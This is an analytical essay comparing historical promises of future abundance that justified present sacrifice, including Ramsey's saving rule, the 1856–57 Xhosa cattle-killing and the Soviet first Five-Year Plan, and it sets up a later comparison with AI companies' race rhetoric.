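# How promises of future abundance have been used to justify present sacrifice and racing: five historical cases and the AI companies

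## The argument for sacrificing now for plenty later

Leaders have often asked people to accept hardship now for the sake of plenty later. In 1856–57, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because prophets had told them that new herds would come. The Soviet government from 1928, and Mao Zedong's government in China from 1958, pushed peasants and workers into crash industrialization with the promise that a rich socialist society was near. American officials promised everyone cheap power from an atomic program whose hazards fell on some citizens. From 1961, South Korea's government asked people to work long hours for low pay, and in that case most of the promised plenty did arrive. Leaders of the companies now building advanced AI hold out the prospect of cured diseases and enormous wealth, and they too tell the public that time is short.

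Three terms make these episodes easier to compare. The *promised abundance* is the lasting plenty that a leader offers as the reward. The *bridge period* is the supposedly short, hard time before it. The *sacrifice* is whatever people give up or risk during that time, such as food, rest, money, safety or life.

### The premises

Put as an argument, the appeal usually runs like this:

1. The future state is far better than the present one, and it lasts.
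2. Only a short, hard period separates people from it.
3. The cost of that period is small beside the gain.
4. Delay is dangerous, because a rival will get there first or a deadline will pass.
5. So people should bear the cost now.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the gain lasts. A gain that lasts forever adds up without limit, so almost any temporary cost looks small next to it. The argument also needs delay to be dangerous, because otherwise someone could accept everything else and still suggest taking thirty years over the work and letting people eat properly in the meantime. When the danger is a competitor, this step is the *race argument*, the claim that one must go fast because a rival will otherwise get there first.

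The argument also depends on the sacrifice causing the abundance. Speakers tend to leave this premise out, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention. But people can go hungry for the sake of a future harvest even when their hunger does nothing to produce it.

The argument's form is sound. Anyone who accepts the premises, and thinks a small sacrifice is worth making for a large gain, has little reason to reject the conclusion, and most people reason this way all the time. For example, a couple might give up restaurants and holidays for three years to save for a deposit on a house. The house is better than their rented flat, and they will have it for decades. They know roughly when they will have enough, they can check their progress on a monthly bank statement, and rising prices may give them a reason to hurry. If one of them loses a job, they can stop saving and keep the money. Most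 importantly, the couple will live in the house they sacrificed for.

Wartime rationing also passes, though less clearly. The enemy is real and may win if ships carry oranges instead of shells, so delay is dangerous. When the government gives everyone the same ration book, people can check that the burden is shared, and everyone will know when the war has ended. But some of the people who sacrifice, such as soldiers who die in the war, don't live to benefit from the peace.

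So the form of the argument settles very little, and the dispute in any real case is over whether the premises are true and who makes the sacrifice. Unlike most leaders in the historical cases, the couple also have a *stopping rule*, a condition fixed in advance under which they will halt or change the effort.

### How much an impartial sum can ask

Suppose, though, that every premise is true. How large a sacrifice would then be right? Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, put the question for a whole nation: how much of its income should it save? Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, reached an answer short enough to write on one line:

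S × u = B − U

*S* is the rate of saving, the pounds per year that the community puts into its capital instead of consuming. *u* is the marginal utility of consumption, the extra satisfaction from spending one more pound, which shrinks as people get richer. *U* is the community's present well-being per year, its satisfaction from consumption less the unpleasantness of its work. *B* is what Ramsey called Bliss, the highest well-being per year that the community could ever reach or approach by piling up capital. In words, the saving rate times the marginal utility of consumption should equal the gap between Bliss and present well-being.

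Ramsey credited the economist John Maynard Keynes with a simple way to see why. Suppose a family that saves £300 a year spends one extra pound, which gives it *u* of enjoyment. It now needs slightly more than a year to save its £300, so it reaches every later level of wealth 1/300 of a year late, a little over a day. The family therefore has one more day at its present level of enjoyment and one day less of Bliss, and loses 1/300 of the difference between a year of each. It should spend the pound if *u* is greater than this loss and save it if *u* is smaller. At the right rate of saving the two are equal, which is the rule.

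Ramsey then gave some numbers as an illustration. A family income of £150 a year gives 2 units of utility, £200 gives 3, £300 gives 4, £500 gives 5, £1,000 gives 6, £2,000 gives 7, and £5,000 gives 8, which is Bliss. On these figures, a family with £500 should save about £300 and live on £200. Its utility would then be 3, which is 5 units short of Bliss. A curve through the neighboring figures puts the value of one more pound at about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 times 1/60 equals that shortfall. Saving only £200 would be too little, because an extra pound of spending would bring the family only about 1/120 of a unit, while the resulting delay in reaching Bliss would lose it 1/50.

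Ramsey admitted that saving three fifths of income is "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". If Bliss is set at 10 units instead of 8 and nothing else changes, the same method has the family saving roughly £350 and living on £150, the lowest income in the table. Persuading the family that the promised future is better than it thought is therefore enough to justify more saving, even if the family is no richer today. Ramsey himself noted that the chance that future inventions will raise the level of Bliss is a reason to save more, although the chance that they will make income easier to earn is a reason to save less.

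An even odder result is that the amount the family should save out of a given income does not depend on the interest rate, as long as the rate is above zero. A planner would therefore ask the public to save the same amount from that income whether projects returned one per cent a year or ten.

The required saving is so high because of two choices Ramsey made. He let the community live for ever, so any course that stays short of Bliss eventually loses an infinite amount, and he refused to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. He wrote that discounting them is "ethically indefensible" and comes from a weak imagination. Later in the paper he worked through the mathematics of a steady discount, which lowers the required saving. But discounting treats people as less important because they are born later, which is hard to defend when stated so baldly.

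Ramsey also acknowledged his simplifying assumptions. He ignored how consumption and labor are divided among the members of the community, so his rule doesn't cover cases where some people save and others benefit. He assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume the savings and that no misfortune would sweep them away, and he called the possibility of wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had neglected. His arithmetic shows what follows if these assumptions hold, but they exclude most of the ways that real promises of abundance go wrong.

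Ramsey's model also describes what people should experience during a justified sacrifice. Their consumption starts low and then rises continually, so a family living on £200 this year has more than £200 next year. A population whose rations shrink every year while the promised plenty stays two years away is not following Ramsey's path.

Few economists took the paper up at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* attributes this to the Great Depression. With about a quarter of workers unemployed in Europe and the United States, economists wanted to know how to fill idle factories, and Ramsey had assumed full employment. Soviet planners had their own model for trading present consumption against future output, which the economist Grigory Feldman published in the same year as Ramsey's paper.

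### Pillars for other people's dance floor

The classic moral objection is eighty years older than Ramsey's paper. In *From the Other Shore*, which the Russian radical Alexander Herzen began in 1848, a speaker asks for whom people are working if progress is the goal, and whether his listener really wants to condemn the living to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". A caryatid is a column carved as a woman. The speaker's second image is of galley slaves up to their knees in mud, dragging a barge with "progress in the future" on its flag. He says that a goal infinitely far away is "no goal, only a deception", and that a proper goal is nearer, at least the laborer's wage or the pleasure of work done. *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous* (Maden 2023) quotes the passage at some length.

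Despite its fame, this objection may not have been Herzen's settled view. The book is part dialogue and part essay, and Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, a Japanese study of it, warns against taking the realistic speaker in the dialogues for Herzen himself and finds the work very contradictory. The objection can hold even if Herzen did not fully accept it.

It contains two complaints. The first is that people are used for the benefit of others, like columns holding up a floor on which they will never dance. The second is that the reward always lies further on, so it never falls due and no one can show that the person who promised it broke the promise.

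Isaiah Berlin (1988), in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, made Herzen's passage the center of a warning about utopias. People can be sure of "the reality of the sacrifice, the dying and the dead", in the words that Maden quotes, but the ideal that people die for stays unrealized, and the habit of sacrificing them grows.

A follower of Ramsey can answer part of this by lowering the value of the reward to reflect its uncertainty, since a large enough reward will still outweigh the sacrifice. Modern calculations that accept some risk of human extinction for the sake of promised gains, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, work this way. Berlin's remark about habit is harder to account for, because it concerns how the people who impose the sacrifice get used to it, so that each round makes the next easier to order. A single calculation made at the start leaves this out.

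Berlin also doubted that there is any final state to reach. Children get the freedom and comfort their grandparents longed for, then face new problems that the old solutions created, and so on without end. If he was right, the future may often be far better, but it will not be a lasting, settled condition that makes up for every earlier sacrifice. This seems to weaken grand promises more than modest ones, because clean water and enough to eat stay good even if the grandchildren have new troubles.

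Berlin allowed that short-term goals may justify sacrifices, and even coercion, if people's plight is desperate enough, but he called mass death for the sake of distant goals a cruel mockery. A leader who says that abundance is five years away, and that catastrophe will follow if the nation delays, claims both the nearness and the desperation that Berlin's exception requires. Whether the leader is honest about the date then becomes a moral question as much as a forecasting one.

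### Whose pain, and whose idea of a good life

The sociologist Peter Berger applied the objection to economic policy. His *Pyramids of Sacrifice* (1974) examined the two main models for developing poor countries, using Brazil as the test case for capitalism and Mao's China for socialism. It also examined the planners and intellectuals who ask other people to give their labor, and even their lives, for a theory.

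Berger proposed two tests, which *Cheering for Capitalism* (2023), a chapter on his work, adopts as its benchmark. The "calculus of pain" is about avoiding human suffering, and the "calculus of meaning" is about respecting the values of the people a policy is supposed to develop. The second test covers losses that Ramsey's units of utility leave out. For example, a planner who moves a village into a commune may raise its grain output but take away what gave the villagers' work meaning.

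In 1974 Berger found fault with both systems and leaned toward some third way. Ten years later, according to First Things' *Christians and Economic Development*, he conceded that he had no clear conception of what this third way was. By 1986 he had concluded from the evidence that capitalism was "the morally safer bet", though people on either side could still use the two tests. A moral standard for sacrifice should work in roughly this way, establishing what planners need to count before someone gathers the evidence.

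### The cost of refusing

Refusing to sacrifice also does harm, and people born later cannot object to a decision that leaves them poor. If Ramsey's family spends all of its £500 each year, it and its descendants stay at 5 units for ever, 3 short of what they could have had. If it saves, it drops by 2 units at the start and then climbs. Anyone who applies Berger's calculus of pain evenly has to include the pain of staying poor, such as the deaths of children from illnesses that a richer country would have treated.

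This reply refutes the view that the living may never be asked to sacrifice anything, which hardly anybody holds. It does much less to justify a leader who wants a particular sacrifice from particular people by a particular date. Even if some saving is right, it doesn't follow that £300 is the right amount, that the poorest should supply it, or that it is acceptable not to ask them first. The people Herzen compared to columns holding up a floor could reasonably agree to hold it up for a while, if they had a say in the matter and their own turn on the floor.

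### The AI vocabulary and four questions

The later part of the comparison, on AI, uses five recurring terms. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A *pause* is a halt or delay in training or releasing a model for safety reasons.

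The same four questions apply to every case, from the Xhosa prophecies to the frontier labs:

- What did leaders promise, and by when?
- What did they ask, and of whom?
- Why, according to them, did speed matter?
- What happened when the promise slipped?

The list includes the date because, as Herzen complained, a promise without one cannot fail. It includes "of whom" because Ramsey's sum leaves that out. The reason for speed deserves separate attention because it removes the slower, gentler alternative, and because a leader can invoke a rival who is not really close. Nearly every large project runs late, so a missed date proves little by itself. How leaders respond is more informative. They may cut the demands, admit the error and let people stop, or they may conclude that the sacrifice was too small and ask for more.

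Four of the five historical cases ended in great harm or left much of the promise unkept, and one largely delivered. That ratio reflects the selection. The cases were chosen because they are instructive and well documented, so they do not show how often such promises succeed. One could easily find five successes among canals, sewers and vaccination campaigns.

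## The Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57

The Xhosa live in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, and in 1800 their kingdom had perhaps 70,000 people. Between April 1856 and May 1857, most of them killed their cattle, and many threw away their grain and left their fields unsown, because prophets had told them that the dead would rise and bring new herds. The dead did not rise, and about 40,000 people starved. The sacrifice could not have brought about what the prophets promised, though the Xhosa had good reasons, given their beliefs, to think it would.

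### Land, war and lungsickness

Each Xhosa chief ran his own district. The king, Sarhili, had great moral authority but could not simply command the other chiefs. The British-ruled Cape Colony lay to the west. Peires's *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986) describes what the colony had done to the kingdom by 1856. The Xhosa lost large tracts of land in the wars of 1812 and 1819, and in 1847 Britain annexed about half the country as British Kaffraria. When the Xhosa there rebelled in 1850, British troops burned their crops and seized their cattle, and by the end of the war in 1853 many families had neither a calf nor a bag of seed corn. Sir George Grey arrived as the new governor in late 1854 and placed British magistrates over the chiefs.

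By then the cattle were dying of lungsickness, a bacterial disease that a Dutch ship carrying Friesian bulls had brought to the Cape in September 1853. It spread along the wagon roads. Infected animals gasped for air, stopped eating and wasted away. The Xhosa fenced off their herds, burned the surrounding pasture and kept strange cattle out, but an animal could carry the disease without symptoms, and some herds collapsed eighteen months after their owners thought the danger had passed. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. The usual estimate of about 100,000 dead cattle is based on the number of hides the Xhosa had sold by August 1856. It could be too high, because some of those hides came from animals that people had killed in obedience to the prophets, or too low, because the law forbade selling the hides of diseased cattle and many owners must have thrown them away.

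Xhosa families depended on their cattle for milk, marriage payments and sacrifices to their ancestors, as well as meat. By October 1855, five prophets in the districts that the disease had reached first were telling people to kill their cattle and stop sowing. Rumors spread that the Russians, then at war with Britain in the Crimea, were dead Xhosa warriors returning to free the country.

### What the spirits asked for

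Nongqawuse was about sixteen, an orphan living with her uncle Mhlakaza near the mouth of the Gxarha River, in the part of the country that Sarhili still ruled independently. The best-known account of her vision comes from William Gqoba, a Xhosa newspaper editor who had lived through the events and published a history of them in 1888. Bradford and Qotole translate it in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*. In Gqoba's telling, Nongqawuse and another girl were keeping birds off the crops when two men approached them and gave the names of people who had died long ago. The girls took the men's message home, and everybody laughed at it. But the strangers came back, Mhlakaza took up the message, and word went out to the chiefs.

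The spirits wanted the Xhosa to kill all their cattle, because defiled hands had reared them. People were to empty their grain pits, stop sowing and give up witchcraft. To prepare, they were also to dig bigger grain pits and build new houses and cattle-folds. Then the dead would rise, young and healthy, new cattle would come up with them, and the pits would fill by themselves.

Some versions went further, promising that the blind would see and the old would be young again. A settler heard that clothing and household goods would also come out of the ground. In 1975 an oral historian summed up the promise as "Everything would be totally in abundance".

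The believers expected to eat from the new herds themselves, beside their risen parents, within weeks or months, so Herzen's complaint about people who hold up a floor for others to dance on doesn't apply here. They had reason to hurry even without a rival, because they believed that the dead would rise sooner if the cattle died sooner, and that a great storm would sweep into the sea everyone who refused to kill.

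### Why it made sense

Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, set out to explain why orders that look bizarre to outsiders seemed sensible to most Xhosa at the time. He began with their theory of disease, which held that serious illness always had a cause. When cattle died in large numbers, the likely causes were a sorcerer or the anger of the dead at people's own misconduct. Sarhili had acted on the first explanation, putting more than twenty people to death for witchcraft or for breaking quarantine, but the cattle kept dying.

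The remaining explanation was misconduct. The Xhosa idea of witchcraft included adultery and incest as well as sorcery, so few people could swear they were innocent of it. Peires thinks that defeat in war also left people feeling unclean, though he admits he has no hard evidence for this. If wrongdoing had tainted the herds, the old animals would infect the pure new ones, so the old ones had to be killed first. The same reasoning applied to the grain.

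Killing the cattle also gave the Xhosa a claim to the promised reward. By custom, someone who wanted rain gave the rainmaker a gift, someone who wanted to cross a river gave one to the river people, and the gift entitled the giver to the benefit. Sacrificing cattle to the spirits worked in a similar way, and it was also the usual remedy when the spirits were angry. Xhosa religion therefore explained how sacrifice would bring the reward, which people who promise abundance tend not to do.

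The idea of resurrection was already familiar to the Xhosa. They believed that the dead stayed close to the living and looked after them or punished them, and their word for rising from the dead was also their everyday word for getting up in the morning. They also believed that the first cattle had come out of a cavern in the earth, which might open again. Missionaries had been preaching the resurrection since at least 1816. Around the same time, a Xhosa prophet named Nxele, who mixed Christian teaching with older beliefs, had told people to kill their red cattle and destroy their corn so that the dead and new herds would rise.

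Finally, many owners thought they had little to lose by giving up their cattle. They expected the animals to die anyway, and they couldn't eat the meat or legally sell the hide of a beast that lungsickness had killed. Slaughtering it first at least saved the meat and hide. A man with a hundred cattle left out of 2,500 might reasonably have thought he was sacrificing very little. But this reasoning didn't apply to crops, because lungsickness didn't threaten them, and a family that stopped sowing gave up the next year's food.

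The pattern of belief mostly confirms that the disease mattered. The only chiefdom that refused altogether, Anta's, was high in the mountains, where lungsickness never arrived. Chief Feni held out for almost a year, then began killing in April 1857 when his own herd fell sick, although the prophecies had plainly failed by then. But the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, reported losing at least 90 per cent of their cattle, and almost all of them refused to kill the rest. Chiefs Kama and Toyise also refused, though the disease had badly hurt their districts. Peires concluded that lungsickness was necessary for the movement but could not explain it alone.

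### Each missed date raised the demand

In July 1856 Sarhili visited the Gxarha, was convinced, and ordered people throughout the country to kill their cattle. The prophets set the first date for mid-August. When nothing happened, Sarhili announced that people had spoiled the prophecy by selling cattle instead of sacrificing them. Many had sold theirs because the early instructions seem to have been only to get rid of the animals. After this first failure, Nongqawuse said that owners must preserve the "breath" of each beast so that it could rise again. Because of this stricter rule, believers stopped selling live cattle at good prices.

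Soon afterwards came the sowing season, which chiefs customarily opened. The believers left their land bare, and some trampled the gardens of neighbors who had planted. A family that had lost its herd but planted a crop would have had something to eat in early 1857, so the decision not to sow probably did the most to prevent recovery.

The November date passed too. Around then, a naval ship that Grey had sent to the mouth of the Kei River turned back after a series of mishaps, and seeing this encouraged believers again. In December the prophets insisted that the dead would not rise until Nxito, a chief who did not believe them, returned to the district. According to South African History Online, a public history site whose overview relies heavily on Peires's later book, Nxito came back, still didn't believe, and told the king that Mhlakaza had nothing to show. Mhlakaza then arranged for Nxito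 to meet some of the risen people, and Nxito sent a man ahead to spy. Mhlakaza caught the spy and said that Nxito's lack of faith had driven the risen people away.

Sarhili had so far kept part of his herd. In January 1857, after another prophesied date passed unfulfilled, he killed cattle on a large scale. The most anticipated day came in February. Gqoba describes believers fastening their doors and peering through the gaps for a blood-red sun that was supposed to set almost as soon as it rose. "The sun rose like any other", he wrote. The prophets set one more date, in May, before the movement ended.

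The Xhosa called believers *amathamba*, the soft or compliant ones, and those who refused *amagogotya*. Peires translates the second name as "hard", notes that people often used it to mean stingy or disloyal, and argues that wealthy men who had done well out of trade with the colony made up the core of the group. Bradford and Qotole reject "stingy" and think the word meant someone who would not believe or obey a seer. In their reading the refusers were skeptical of prophecy, while in Peires's they were protecting their property. If the name covered both meanings, it would have let believers treat doubt as a kind of selfishness.

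The people who refused to kill their cattle unintentionally helped keep belief in the prophecy alive. According to the prophecy, the new cattle would not rise until all the old ones were dead. As long as a neighbor still had a cow, believers could not take a missed date as evidence that the prophecy was false. They blamed the neighbor, and their remedy was always more killing. The prophets set several conditions for the rising, but none under which people were to give up and keep their remaining cattle. Peires points out that the unbelievers' resistance delayed the discovery that the prophecies were false.

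Unbelievers also suffered for refusing to kill their cattle. Gqoba wrote that many people killed theirs out of fear of their relatives' spears. Wives left husbands who insisted on sowing. Smith, the unbelieving son of a believing chief, said of his father, "I would kill him before I would kill my cattle." Believers raided the herds of unbelievers, and in March 1857 a party attacked two homesteads, killed the men and drove off the cattle. Some people gave in to the pressure without believing the prophecy. Gxabagxaba, an old councillor of Sarhili's, finally killed his herd, saying he did so out of obedience to the king and not because he believed. He lost his mind and died soon afterwards.

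People who had already slaughtered their herds presumably had the strongest reason to want their neighbors to do the same, because otherwise they would have to accept that their loss had been for nothing. Psychologists later studied this reaction in other groups whose prophecies had failed.

### How many took part, and how many died

Most accounts repeat Peires's figures, that about 85 per cent of adult men took part, some 400,000 cattle died at their owners' hands and 40,000 people starved. He estimated participation by comparing counts of men from January and December 1857 in the seven chiefdoms of British Kaffraria where the movement was strongest. Only 16.6 per cent of the men were still there in December. He took the missing men to be believers whom hunger had killed or driven out, and some of those who remained had believed too. The inference is reasonable, but the counts measure absence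 rather than cattle-killing. An unbeliever who left after raiders took his herd would count as a believer, and chiefdoms elsewhere may have been more divided.

The cattle figure comes from a letter by the British commissioner Charles Brownlee, dated 7 January 1857, so it must leave out any cattle killed in the last weeks before the great day in February. For the deaths, Peires relied on a Cape newspaper and a bishop, whose figures agreed with his own estimate. British Kaffraria's population fell by nearly 80,000, from about 105,000 to under 27,000, but not all of those people died. At least 40,000 Xhosa left their homes to look for food, and many of them survived. The population figures also exclude Sarhili's independent country. The true toll could be some way above or below 40,000.

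### What Grey did with the famine

Grey had told the Cape Parliament in 1855 that he meant to break the power of the chiefs and turn their people toward wage labor. He did little to stop the cattle-killing. South African History Online reports that he prevented Brownlee from going to confront the prophets and ordered magistrates not to help unbelievers who begged for protection. Once people were starving, he suppressed a private relief committee and had officials give rations only to those who agreed to work in the colony. New laws barred the Xhosa from looking for work there on their own and required registered contracts. Peires found that 29,142 had registered as laborers by the end of 1857. Grey wrote that the disaster "may be made a stepping stone for the future settlement of the country".

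The colony next removed the chiefs. Courts sentenced Maqoma to twenty years in prison over a murder committed in his absence, and Phatho to five years over stolen horses. Colonial forces then invaded Sarhili's country, which was already starving, and drove him across the Mbashe River. Almost all the remaining Xhosa land went to white settlers or to African clients of the colony, none of whom had sacrificed anything for it.

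The British government gave a more favorable account. In December 1857 the Colonial Secretary, Henry Labouchere, told the Commons that Grey and the colonists had done everything possible to relieve the suffering, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He described the labor law as a measure to protect the workers.

### Whose plot, if anyone's

Grey claimed that the chiefs had planned the cattle-killing, making their people destroy their food so that desperate men would have to fight the colony. Versions of this claim were still in print in the 1990s. If it were true, the case would be about leaders who knowingly lie and destroy their followers' reserves so that there can be no turning back. Gqoba refuted it in 1888. He wrote that people preparing for war would have killed only oxen, and would have been forging weapons and strengthening shields, which nobody saw them do.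 Peires, in *The Late Great Plot*, adds that Grey had visited the leading chiefs and reported in September 1856 that he was sure there would be no disturbances. The later evidence of a plot came partly from a captive child prophetess, Nonkosi, whom officials had threatened.

Peires wrote in 1987 that most Xhosa instead blamed a plot by Grey to trick their forefathers into ruin. If they are right, the lesson is to ask who planted the promise and who stood to gain from it. Grey certainly gained, and his refusal to intervene looks calculated. But no one has shown that he started the movement, whose main ideas go back to Nxele, a generation before Grey arrived. In Gqoba's account, Nongqawuse also told the chiefs that Grey's other name was Satan, which she would be unlikely to say if she were working for him.

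Peires's own account does not depend on anyone having lied. The believers reasoned carefully from ideas that most of their society shared, and the king who gave the orders destroyed his own wealth along with everyone else's. Peires called their beliefs "neither irrational nor atavistic" and thought they proved fatal because they fitted the situation so well. This version is the most uncomfortable for anyone looking for warning signs, because a leader's sincerity, and even willingness to share the sacrifice, would be no evidence that the promise was sound.

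Peires identified Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliath, a Christian convert who had worked for an Anglican archdeacon until about 1853 and had wanted to be a preacher. This gave the movement a frustrated, Bible-reading organizer and explained its Christian features, but the identification has come under heavy attack. Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, argues that the two were different men and that Peires had revived a rumor from 1856. Peires still insists that Mhlakaza was the main driver, while Bradford and Qotole object that this minimizes the role of the young woman whose name the Xhosa gave to the whole period. If Davies is right, it becomes harder to blame one ambitious man. Missions, Nxele and the Khoi rebels who fought beside the Xhosa in 1850–53 had all spread Christian ideas, so the movement's Christian features don't depend on Mhlakaza having been Goliath. Davies also suggests that historians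 would learn more by asking what cause each version of the story has served.

Klaas's recent *Rectifying the 'false' colonial narrative of Nongqawuse and the cattle culling* argues that the Xhosa killed their cattle to stop lungsickness from spreading, and that the colonists made up the Nongqawuse story to hide their use of the disease as a weapon. eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, a television report on his work, gives a milder version, in which prophecy was not the only cause. One problem with the weapon claim is that the infected ship landed more than a year before Grey, whom Klaas credits with the change of strategy. Another is that the disease also ravaged the herds of the colony's own allies. The prophecy also appears outside colonial records, in Gqoba's account of what Xhosa elders remembered.

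The disease-control argument is stronger. Even before Nongqawuse's prophecy, owners were slaughtering cattle that lungsickness might otherwise kill, and an observer thought that Sarhili at first killed only in herds that were already sick. But disease control does not explain why people also destroyed stored grain and left the fields unsown, which left them almost nothing to fall back on once the cattle were gone. If it did, the killing would be a drastic precaution against a real danger, and the case would teach little about promises of abundance.

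## Soviet industrialization under the first Five-Year Plan, 1928–33

The Soviet case is harder to judge than the Xhosa cattle-killing, which could not have produced new herds. Grain taken from peasants can pay for machines, and machines can make more machines. In 1928 the Soviet government published a Five-Year Plan for turning a farming country into an industrial power. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) estimates that output per head had risen by 80 per cent by 1940. In the intervening years, between 5 and 10.8 million people died in a famine.

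The Bolsheviks, a communist party, seized power in 1917. By 1921, after revolution and civil war, output per head was 63 per cent below its 1913 level, according to Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich's (2024) survey of recent research, *New Russian Economic History*. Lenin's New Economic Policy (NEP) then let peasants farm for themselves and sell their surplus, and by 1928 the economy had mostly recovered. But the party wanted to industrialize, and 87 per cent of workers were still in agriculture, producing only 48 per cent of national output.

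### Who would pay for the factories

Karl Marx used the phrase "primitive accumulation" for the way the first capitalists got their capital, by driving peasants off the land and plundering colonies. In the mid-1920s the Bolshevik economist Yevgeny Preobrazhensky argued that a socialist state needed its own version. The Soviet Union had no colonies, foreigners would lend it little, and its few factories earned too little to pay for many more, so the capital would have to come from private farms. He called this transfer from farms to state industry "primitive socialist accumulation".

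Preobrazhensky proposed manipulating prices rather than simply confiscating grain. The state owned nearly all the large factories, so it could charge peasants more for manufactured goods and pay them less for grain. A peasant who could have swapped ten sacks of rye for a plow might have to hand over fifteen, and the state would use the extra five to fund construction. His main opponent, Nikolai Bukharin, replied that peasants who got a bad price would stop selling.

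The party had already requisitioned "surplus" grain during the civil war, and by 1921 peasants were sowing about 35 per cent less land than in 1916. The smaller harvests helped cause a famine that killed about five million people. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), who recount this in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, think the Bolsheviks concluded that they needed more control over agriculture. They could equally have concluded that there was a limit to how much grain they could take.

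### Feldman's two kinds of factory

In 1928 Grigory Feldman, an economist in the planning administration, published a mathematical version of the case for present sacrifice. Hagemann (2022), in *Feldman and the Strategy for Economic Growth*, credits him with formalizing the idea that a country must prioritize investment in capital goods to grow faster. Few Western economists knew the model until Evsey Domar, a Russian-speaking economist in the United States, wrote about it in 1957.

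Feldman divided the economy into factories that make machines and factories that make things people consume, such as bread and shoes. New machines can go to either kind. The planner's main decision is the share of new machines, *g*, that goes back into making machines. In a simple version where nothing wears out, three lines describe the whole economy:

Yearly growth of M = g × a × M

Yearly growth of K = (1 − g) × a × M

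Consumption = a × K

*M* is the capital in the machine sector, *K* is the capital in the consumer sector, and *a* is the yearly output from one unit of capital. Each year the machine sector turns out *a* × *M* of new machines, and the planner splits them. If the sectors start with *M*₀ and *K*₀, then after *t* years the consumer sector has

K = K₀ + M₀ × ((1 − g) ÷ g) × (e^(g × a × t) − 1)

where *e* is the constant 2.718 that appears in all steady compound growth. Raising *g* makes the compound growth faster but shrinks the fraction in front of it, so consumers get a smaller share of something that grows more quickly.

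An imaginary country has 20 units of capital in the machine sector and 80 in the consumer sector, and each unit produces 0.3 units of output a year. It therefore consumes 24 units a year at the start. A gentle plan sets *g* at 0.2, and consumption then grows by a steady 6 per cent a year. A crash plan sets *g* at 0.8.

| Year | Consumption that year, gentle plan | Consumption that year, crash plan | Total so far, gentle plan | Total so far, crash plan |
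|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 27 | 140 | 127 |
| 10 | 44 | 39 | 329 | 288 |
| 12 | 49 | 49 | 422 | 375 |
| 16 | 63 | 92 | 645 | 645 |
| 20 | 80 | 205 | 928 | 1,203 |

Yearly consumption under the crash plan catches up after about 12 years. By then people have gone without 47 units in all, nearly two years' worth of their starting consumption. Making up that loss takes another four years, and by year 20 the crash plan provides more than twice as much consumption a year.

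How strongly this supports the crash plan depends on *a*. In the formula, *a* and *t* appear only multiplied together, so if a unit of capital yields 0.15 instead of 0.3, everything takes twice as long. Yearly consumption catches up after 24 years, and total consumption after 32. In year 12, when people had expected to draw level, they would be consuming about a sixth less than under the gentle plan. New factories with untrained workers and missing parts could easily produce half of what the engineers expected.

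Feldman's model also includes no reason for the planner to stop putting off consumer goods. At *g* = 0.95 consumption takes a little over 17 years to catch up, but it eventually overtakes the 0.8 plan as well. A planner who cares only about the distant future will therefore always want to delay the shift to consumer goods, and at *g* = 1 that shift never comes. Ramsey's rule, published the same year, accounts for the hardship of the people doing the saving, which Feldman's equations leave out.

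The reference entry *Feldman, Grigory Alexandrovich* notes that they also leave out food, foreign exchange and skilled labor, all of which were likely to run short as growth sped up. Feldman hoped to get more from each unit of capital by running factories for several shifts, but that would have required more workers and more food for them. He apparently spent several years in labor camps and came out very ill in 1953.

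The model's most serious omission is that consumption cannot fall. Even the crash plan raises it by 1.5 per cent in the first year, whereas actual Soviet consumption fell. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, a summary of his 2003 book *Farm to Factory*, puts the food supply at about 2,500 calories per person per day in the late 1920s and 2,022 in 1932. Allen is one of the more favorable judges of Soviet industrialization. In the model, the consumer sector only has to wait for new machines, but much of the Soviet consumer sector consisted of peasant farms, which the government was breaking up.

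### "Fifty or a hundred years behind"

On 4 February 1931 Stalin addressed a Moscow conference of 728 factory directors, engineers, foremen and officials. Some people were asking whether the country could slow down a little, but in the speech, *The Tasks of Business Executives*, Stalin (1931) said the pace had to increase. He said that those who fall behind get beaten, and that Russia had been beaten by enemies including Mongol khans, Turkish beys, Swedish feudal lords, Polish and Lithuanian gentry, and British and French capitalists. He warned that the country was "fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries" and would "go under" unless it made up the distance in ten years.

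Stalin's argument is a very pure form of the race argument. He didn't say which country would attack or when, why he chose ten years instead of fifteen, or how far the country could close the gap at a slower pace. Foreign armies had invaded Russia many times, and listeners who remembered the foreign troops of the civil war didn't need much persuading, but past defeats didn't show how fast the country had to industrialize.

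Stalin also justified the effort by the party's obligations to the workers and peasants of the Soviet Union, and by its "more serious and more important" obligations to the workers of the whole world. By this reasoning, a Ukrainian peasant giving up grain in 1931 did so partly for foreign workers, whose claim Stalin ranked above the peasant's own.

In his report to the party leadership, *The Results of the First Five-Year Plan*, Stalin (1933) said the plan was meant to make the country industrial, self-reliant and able to defend itself, to move farming into large collectives, and to lay the economic basis for a classless society. As a reason for the plan, he quoted Lenin, who had written in 1917 that the choice was to "perish or drive full steam ahead". He also quoted Lenin's statement from the 1920s that economic victory would come through steady but slow progress, and that "it cannot be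 fast". Stalin said the plan had confirmed this, although its pace was fast.

### Five years in four

By the time of the 1931 speech, the party had decided to complete the five-year plan in four years. The executives were now promising to complete it in three years in the most important branches of industry, which meant raising industrial output by 45 per cent in 1931.

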